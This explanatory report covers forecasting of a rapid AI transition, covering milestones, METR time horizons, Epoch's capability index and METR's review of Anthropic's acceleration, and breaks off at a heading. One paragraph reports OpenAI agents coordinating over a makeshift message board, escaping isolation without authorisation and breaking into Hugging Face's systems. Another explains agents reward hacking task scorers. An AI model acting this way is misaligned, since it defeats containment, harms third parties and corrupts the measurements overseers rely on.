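# Forecasting how AI capabilities, deployment and control arrangements change during a rapid transition

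## What changes in a rapid AI transition, and what can be forecast

A rapid AI transition is a period in which AI capabilities advance several times faster than before, mainly because AI systems do the research that improves AI. Computer scientists have discussed the possibility for decades, but it became a practical question once AI companies began to report that their own models wrote most of their code. In November 2026, the research nonprofit METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic, one of those companies, was progressing at roughly twice its earlier pace, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected warnings from prominent people in AI safety of disaster within months.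 It also noted that most of the AI safety community expects extreme risks to be a few years away, and that many of the premises behind the warnings are disputed.

### Capabilities, deployment and control

Forecasts of a rapid AI transition often fail to distinguish three subjects that can change separately. Capabilities are what AI systems can do. Deployment is where and for what purposes people use those systems. Control arrangements are the rules, institutions and technical limits that determine who may build, run, inspect, restrict or stop them.

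The gaps between them are already visible. Unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026 were behind Anthropic's faster progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Capabilities and internal deployment (the use of a model inside the company that built it) had changed, but customers had no access to these models, and METR could examine them only because Anthropic allowed it.

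These speeds differ partly because software feeds back into research quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a company can use an improved model in its own research almost at once, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. Deployment in the physical world adds further delays. In their example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture, ship and administer each vaccine dose.

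Control arrangements depend on human thought, learning and negotiation, which would not speed up in a rapid transition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first bomb test. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to reply to Khrushchev. If every process sped up equally, history would run faster but come out the same. Because people would not speed up, the scenario is more like a century of ordinary length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

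That example does not prove that oversight must always lag. A company can withdraw a model from its own staff overnight. Chan and colleagues also say that AI could speed up safety research, and that in cyber security, where attack and defence are both largely digital, the two might keep pace with each other. But they expect legal and institutional safeguards to take years. Mother Jones reported that requirements for independent audits were still being developed in state laws, White House agreements and Congress.

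### Where the terms come from

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 about machines that might surpass their makers. The version of this idea that lasted comes from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an even better one. He called the result an intelligence explosion.

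Later writers argued mostly about speed. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as the case for a fast takeoff and Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* as the case for a slow one. ("Takeoff" is the stretch from highly automated AI research to systems far beyond human ability.)

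The term "intelligence explosion" now refers to a rate of progress, and doesn't require a machine that already surpasses everyone. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics, define it as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. In the mechanism they describe, better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better systems. Diminishing returns, scarce computing power, tasks that resist automation and slow steps such as long training runs all limit this acceleration. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it, and they concede that nobody has a precise test for when one begins. A rapid transition is a broader notion, since progress could run at three times its old speed for a while and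 then level off.

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean quite different degrees of automation, which causes confusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines it as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. By that definition, it is already under way. The Indian Express reserves the phrase for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention, and nobody has shown such a system. A claim that recursive self-improvement "has started" is therefore hard to interpret unless the speaker also states how much of the work people still do.

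### The ladder of milestones

Many current forecasts use a set of milestones that the AI Futures Project defined.

| Milestone | What it means |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | An AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | AI can do all parts of AI research better than the best human researchers |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work |
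| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

AC is a test of whether a company would prefer AI without engineers to engineers without AI (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). It is easy to misread, because a company could prefer the AI and still gain from keeping some engineers. A high share of AI-written code doesn't show that engineers can be replaced either. By Anthropic's own count, AI's share of its code rose from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, but the people who decide what to build and check the result may be hard to replace even when they type very little.

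AC and SAR differ mainly in what the project calls research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Like an automated coder, a superhuman researcher carries out experiments faster, but it can also tell which ones are worth the computing time. SAR also has a preference test. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places SAR roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

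The higher milestones are vaguer. The step from SAR to TED-AI extends from one field to nearly all of them, and the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes its translation from research ability to general ability as very rough. No one has a unit for measuring the "twice the margin" that defines superintelligence, so observers would probably not agree that it had arrived until some time afterwards.

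### Arrival, takeoff and the point of no return

When a milestone arrives and how soon the next one follows are separate questions, so a forecaster can expect the first to come late and the next to follow quickly. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a median forecast of mid-2032 for full coding automation, but a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of it. He has since moved his dates much earlier. In some runs of the project's model, going from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence took only months. In others, the acceleration died out and further progress had to wait for more computing power.

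A change in the general pace of progress affects both when a takeoff starts and how long it lasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the project published in April 2025, placed the whole takeoff in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and calculated that at this rate the same takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. It would start later and last about 50% longer.

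Neither date is a forecast of when people lose the ability to change course. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi (2026), defines the point of no return as the time after which, for practical purposes, human decisions can no longer change how events play out. It need not coincide with any rung of the ladder. A weaker system with wide access and careless operators might close off options that a more capable system under firm restraints might leave open. Mowshowitz considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not, and a point of no return that year "realistic" but unlikely.

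"Loss of control" is even less precise. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, an OpenAI researcher complained that some people use such language as a euphemism for human extinction and others for a gradual loss of influence. The term also has a much narrower sense, in which particular systems escape the limits their operators set. This happened in July 2026, when roughly 1,000 or more OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a security test coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was a serious failure of containment but not a point of no return, because OpenAI could still respond, and it afterwards put more of its researchers onto safety work. Other people can also take away a society's ability to change course, and Chan and colleagues and *Preparing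 for the Intelligence Explosion* both treat a seizure of power by whoever commands the most advanced systems as a danger in its own right.

### Forecasts with conditions attached

Most short-timeline forecasts now in circulation are conditional. When Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. Three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had made a stricter assumption in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

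A forecast that assumes no slowdown differs from an unconditional one. In a made-up example, a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by some date without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The unconditional chance is 0.7 × 60% plus 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. A forecaster who says 60% and one who says 45% may agree entirely about the technology and differ only in whether their forecasts include the chance that politics causes a slowdown.

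Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. If a forecast assumes that governments and companies will not slow development, but they do and the milestone fails to appear, the forecast was neither right nor wrong. This matters for the forecast by Lifland and colleagues because they published it with a plea for an industry-wide pause, and so hope that its condition will fail. Other conditions concern the technology. One simple model on their list, by Tom Davidson, yields superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration, which is disputed.

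### Uplift and acceleration

Uplift is the amount a person or team gets done with AI divided by the amount they would get done without it. Acceleration is the current rate of capability progress divided by an earlier rate, whatever the cause. News reports often treat the two as interchangeable, but they can differ greatly.

If a research project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent coding, and AI makes coding 2 times faster, the project takes 80 hours and goes 1.25 times faster overall. If AI makes coding 12 times faster, the project still takes about 63 hours and goes only about 1.6 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the other 60 hours of work would limit the overall speed-up to about 1.67 times. In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *u* times faster, the speed-up of the whole is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*u*).

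The example assumes that the other 60 hours do not change. In practice they might shrink, because AI also helps with reading and analysis, or grow, because someone must check what the AI wrote. The work itself may also change. In a July note on researcher uplift at Anthropic, METR (2026) raised the possibility that AI speeds people up more than twentyfold on low-stakes code that they would never otherwise have written and that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. Such code inflates an uplift figure but adds little to progress.

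Even if AI makes researchers faster across their whole job, overall progress does not speed up by the same factor, because AI research also needs computing power to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With compute held fixed, doubling progress takes about 3.5 times the labour, which is also what the METR note guessed. Anthropic's own estimate was far more conservative. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* reports that the company thought doubling overall progress would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed. The post interprets this as something like a fortyfold uplift, and its author expected labour that much faster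 to give much more than a doubling. Greenblatt's formula would give a speedup of between seven and eight times.

These distinctions help explain two figures from Anthropic that seem inconsistent. Staff who used its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, while benchmark scores had risen at roughly twice the earlier rate. The first figure came from informal polls and interviews about the latest model. The second was an average over the year since October 2025, and the tools were weaker for much of that year. On Greenblatt's formula, a true twelvefold gain in labour would make progress nearly four times as fast, so either the self-reports are too high or the benchmark scores don't yet reflect the full gain, and quite possibly both.

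AI progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI's own contribution to research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy requires both progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate and a plausible case that AI, rather than extra computing power or some other input, is responsible. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli puts the share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power too.

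### Kinds of evidence

No single method covers capabilities, deployment and control together. The main kinds of evidence bear on different questions:

- Benchmark trends: how fast do models improve on fixed tests, and where does the line lead if it holds? Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI and Google data that such trends badly overstate what models manage in real research.
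- Measurements inside AI companies: how much of the research does AI do now, and is progress there any faster?
- Trials and field studies: how much sooner do people finish a given piece of work? In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants with a newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach what an older one allowed in eight. That is a comparison of two models, not of AI with no AI.
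- Mathematical models: if AI takes over a given share of research, does progress speed up or fade?
- Surveys, forecasting panels and interviews: what do informed people expect, and how much does the answer depend on the wording? One 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median of 2047 or 2116 for human-level AI, depending on the definition.
- Written scenarios: in what order could events plausibly follow one another, and which early signs would show that they had begun to?
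- The record of deployment and oversight: what have companies, users and governments actually done, and how long did it take them?

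## Extrapolation from benchmark trends

The simplest way to forecast AI capabilities is to plot past test scores against time and extend the line. A single benchmark (a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of scoring them) rarely allows this for long, because models soon approach full marks and the benchmark becomes "saturated", or unable to register further improvement. The harder test that replaces it uses a different scale, so forecasters cannot join the old scores to the new ones. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR set out to solve this problem with its time horizon, which grades tasks by how long they take people. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead combined many benchmarks statistically into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

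### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The paper's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take a person anywhere from about a second to many hours.

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

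It then runs the AI model on every task, normally six times, and a program scores each attempt. Success rates generally fall as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

success rate = *h* / (*h* + *t*)

where *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. That length is the 50% time horizon. With *h* at 16 hours, the model would succeed on 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be four hours. METR's full version also estimates how steeply the curve falls, which differs from model to model.

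The last step is to plot the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from the version of the task set that METR (2026) released in January, and the value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, so the January figures for those models are too high.

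| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
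| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | unreliable above 16 hours |

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than that. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

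### Competing doubling times

A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, compared with about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. METR estimated both doubling times, using many of the same models.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gave the first doubling time, for models released since 2019, and added that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026 METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a larger set of tasks and fitted the trend over three periods. For the longest period, it combined the new estimates with its old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it had not run on the new tasks. The doubling time for that period was 196 days, or just over six months, the same as on the old tasks and close to the original estimate. It was 131 days for models released since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161, and 89 days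 for models released since 2024, for which METR published no interval.

The choice of tasks also changed the estimated doubling time. On the old task set, the two shorter periods had given 165 and 109 days. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two task sets measure slightly different trends.

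Later estimates of the doubling time cluster around four months. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* reports fits from METR's results file for 26 models up to April 2026, which give a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days overall. METR extended the chart in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results for publicly available models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account that the horizon continues to double about every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a four-month doubling time to the original plot, but that plot's headline figure was seven months.

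A start date can also mislead in the other direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated doubling times of 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. He concluded that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, well short of the jump he had thought possible. A forecaster who looked only at the months around one strong release could have concluded that progress had sped up far more.

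Choosing a start date therefore requires a view about causes. Around the end of 2024, AI companies began to release "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. They also trained these models much more heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. If that change permanently altered the pace, data from 2020 are of little use for forecasting 2027. If companies gained a temporary boost by scaling up a kind of training that had used little computing power, the boost should fade once that training takes a large share of their computing power, and the longer trend would be a better guide. The reported 3.6-month doubling suggests that the boost had not faded on METR's tasks by November 2026.

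### How ECI puts benchmarks on one scale

Epoch's index estimates the relative difficulty of tests from the scores of models that have taken more than one, so nobody has to time human workers. If several models score about 95% on one test and 30% on another, those scores show how much harder the second test is. Epoch can then place a newer model that took only the harder test on the same scale as an older model that took only the easier one.

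The statistical method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the version that it used for a similar index of mathematics benchmarks. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance. If *a* is 1, a model one unit above has a 73% chance and a model two units above has 88%. A computer searches for the values of *θ*, *a* and *b* that best reproduce all the results at once. ECI works in much the same way, but with scores on whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

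ECI units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two models came out about 14 months apart, in June 2024 and August 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the 20-point gap amounts to four doublings, or one about every three and a half months. This is close to the faster METR fits but does not independently confirm them, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

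Forecasters use such conversions to estimate horizons that METR has not measured. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index (AECI) to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That estimate holds only if the relation between AECI scores and time horizons continues beyond the range where it has been checked.

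### Epoch's test for acceleration

An upward bend is easy to see in hindsight, and a flexible enough curve will fit almost any history, so Epoch AI's April 2026 study judged curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. It compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date. It fitted each one to the scores of early models, predicted the scores of later ones and measured the error, then added the next model to the training data and repeated the process. Its main criterion was the error over the following six months.

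It applied this test to four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning problems. It found strong evidence in the first three that progress had sped up since 2023. Across those three, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. The conclusion held under four ways of preparing the data, including one that counted only the main numbered releases of three large companies.

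Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch suggests this may be because companies have not been training their models for the benchmark's conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But Epoch also had only about a year of data on the benchmark from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change of pace.

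This result supports a speed-up in progress, which is weaker than evidence of a rapid transition. Two straight lines describe a single step up to a faster but steady pace, whereas AI that increasingly sped up its own development would make the line keep bending upward. Several upward-bending curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on one growth rate. Such curves can agree closely over the six months of the test and differ greatly two years later. An earlier comparison by METR, on models from 2019 to March 2025, found a plain exponential much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola.

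The verdict also depends on the scale, because stretching one part of the scale turns a straight line into a curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example in METR's data by re-analysing 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

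Leading models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023, with a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and o1 in December 2024, which Lee puts at 40 minutes. Trends fitted to data starting in 2023 or 2024 include some or all of the stretch and may overstate the underlying pace. But the easy stretch cannot explain the growth in 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was already 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling about every 113 days.

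The scale matters less for predicting only when the horizon will reach a given length. If the past pattern continues, that prediction can hold even if some doublings represent larger gains in ability than others.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

A full-time work-month is about 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by 12). Going from a 16-hour horizon to 167 hours is a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, and reaching 167 hours from there takes 5.4 doublings.

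| Doubling time | Basis | Months to 167 hours at 50% success | Months to 167 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 10 | 16 |
| 4 months | Later readings | 14 | 22 |
| 196 days | METR, models since 2019 | 22 | 35 |
| 210 days | Greenblatt's historical figure | 23 | 37 |

Counted from April 2026, the 50% column gives dates from about February 2027 to March 2028. The 80% column gives dates as late as spring 2029. It assumes that the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon, and METR has found the two trends very similar.

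The starting point of 16 hours is a lower bound. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above that length. The model's true horizon may have been considerably longer. If it was 32 hours, every date in the 50% column would come one doubling time earlier, which is three months on the fastest fit and nearly seven on the slowest.

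METR's November results offer a partial check. According to Faisal, again relaying The Information, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work-week. Going from 16 hours to 40 takes 1.3 doublings, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September, about five months after Claude Mythos Preview. That is a little under four months per doubling, close to the middle row of the table. The comparison is rough because METR changed the task set between the two measurements, and because growth would have been slower if Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was already above 16 hours. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours around April 2027 with a 3.6-month doubling time, or around October 2027 with a 196-day one.

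Several mathematical models of AI research start from a trend line like this and adjust it for how much AI speeds up its own development, so any error in the line carries over into the models.

### Weaknesses of the method

The most immediate weakness is a shortage of hard tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and by early 2026 the best models were completing most of what METR had. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on five of those. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 13 times the lower, a larger ratio than that of a work-month to 16 hours. The central estimate of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and Lee points out that nobody could tell whether the increase was real or a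 statistical artefact. Lee also cites David Rein of METR, who stressed that the group means it when it calls its results very noisy.

METR acknowledged in March that small choices in the analysis matter more as the tasks run out. The 20% cut it made then was relatively small, equal to about a third of a doubling, or one to two months of progress on most of the fits. The November update eased the shortage by adding much longer tasks. But according to Newsroom America, the lengths of these tasks are estimates, and it is hard to find people who will spend weeks on a task to be timed.

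Scores also depend on how METR counts cheating. AI agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review those runs before it settles the scores. The choice of how to count cheating can change the result a lot when there are few long tasks. Suppose that a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks and passes six, two of them by cheating. Using the simple formula above and only these tasks, counting the cheats as passes gives a horizon of 24 hours, leaving them out gives 16 hours, and counting them as failures gives just under 11. The same runs therefore produce a highest estimate more than double the lowest. Counting a cheat as a failure may understate ability, since the model might have solved the task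 legitimately without the shortcut.

A 50% success rate is useful only where failures do little harm and are easy to detect. An agent trying to speed up a program can fail repeatedly without much harm, because a timer shows when it has succeeded, but an agent that chooses the wrong experiment to run could waste a month of computing power. On the simple curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of only about ten minutes at 99%. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones would distort the result, so the ten-minute figure only illustrates how fast the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises.

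Estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. METR's testers come to each task without background, like a new employee or an outside contractor, and METR expects that its timings overstate how long a professional would need in their own job. Naam cites an estimate that the difference may be as much as tenfold. In that case, a 167-hour task on METR's scale would take someone who knows the project about 17 hours. A constant tenfold error would leave the doubling time unchanged but delay the point at which AI can do a month of an insider's work by more than three doublings. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects more fundamentally that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers, and that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

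Witkin's other objection is that the tasks are tidier than real work, and METR largely concedes the facts behind it. A program can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, few require care with a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In a study listed in its *Notes*, METR also examined AI-written software changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

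The November update tested work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same report found that the horizon was still growing exponentially. The results on judgment matter for forecasts of a rapid transition because choosing what to investigate is a large part of AI research, and reinforcement learning is hardest to apply where no program can quickly check the answer. Epoch gave the same caution about its own finding, since the three measures that accelerated all lean towards programming and mathematics.

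Whether this undermines the extrapolation depends on how the less tidy work is changing. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and ordinary computer use, with less robust data for many of them. METR found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed greatly. If judgment follows the same pattern from a lower starting point, the extrapolated dates are too early but the general shape of the trend is right. Agents have also improved on real research tasks at OpenAI, where their estimated success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. That is still far below what a work-week horizon would suggest, and Naam argues that the gap is widening.

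## Measurements inside AI companies

An AI company can track aspects of its own progress that public benchmarks don't record, including which tasks its researchers give to AI agents, how many of those tasks the agents finish, how much computing power goes into experiments, and how well models score before outsiders can use them. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published some of this information, and Anthropic let METR see much more.

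OpenAI divides its figures into the inputs to research, the research process, and the resulting improvement in models. Only the figures on model improvement measure acceleration.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's study ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

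Anthropic gave METR wide access. According to METR's summary, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical figures on the efficiency of its training methods, training compute, headcounts, records of which staff had contributed to which advances, counts of code, spending on agents, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews, within an agreed scope that left out the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld other information in a small number of cases. The benchmark scores METR analysed were Anthropic's own, since, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

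METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything not already public. METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed "in the coming weeks".

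The redactions prevent outsiders from judging how strong the hidden evidence is. In thezvi's reading, METR is implying that it has a stronger case than the one it could publish. METR itself was more guarded, writing that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

METR's access exposed one gap between what Anthropic knew and what it published. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly exceed 2 overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. It concluded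 that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

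### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's main statistical evidence came from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models or for METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. If the hardest questions are closer together in difficulty than the index's scale implies, recent models have improved less than their scores suggest. The same problem of scale affects time horizons.

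The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. AECI may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the later rise is not real and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make their scores a poor measure of its own progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis from Forecasting AI Futures, raised nearly the opposite concern, that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for the internal benchmarks included in its index.

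Unreleased models strengthened the case that the change will last. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, its score was well above the earlier trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cautioned that a single point could be a fluke or a company catching up. A one-off jump followed by the old rate of progress would have fitted the public models fairly well. The models Anthropic finished between July and October do not fit that pattern, because their scores kept rising at the faster rate. They are also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's technical document for its model Haiku 5.5, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. However, METR warned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later speed-up look larger.

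METR based its overall judgment on more than AECI. Most of the team concluded that, on tasks with a clear specification, Anthropic's models were probably getting better in October 2026 at about double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. At 1.3 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would make just under 16 months' worth of progress in a year, and at 3 times it would make three years' worth. Forecasts that start from METR's estimate should account for that whole range.

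### OpenAI's smaller increase

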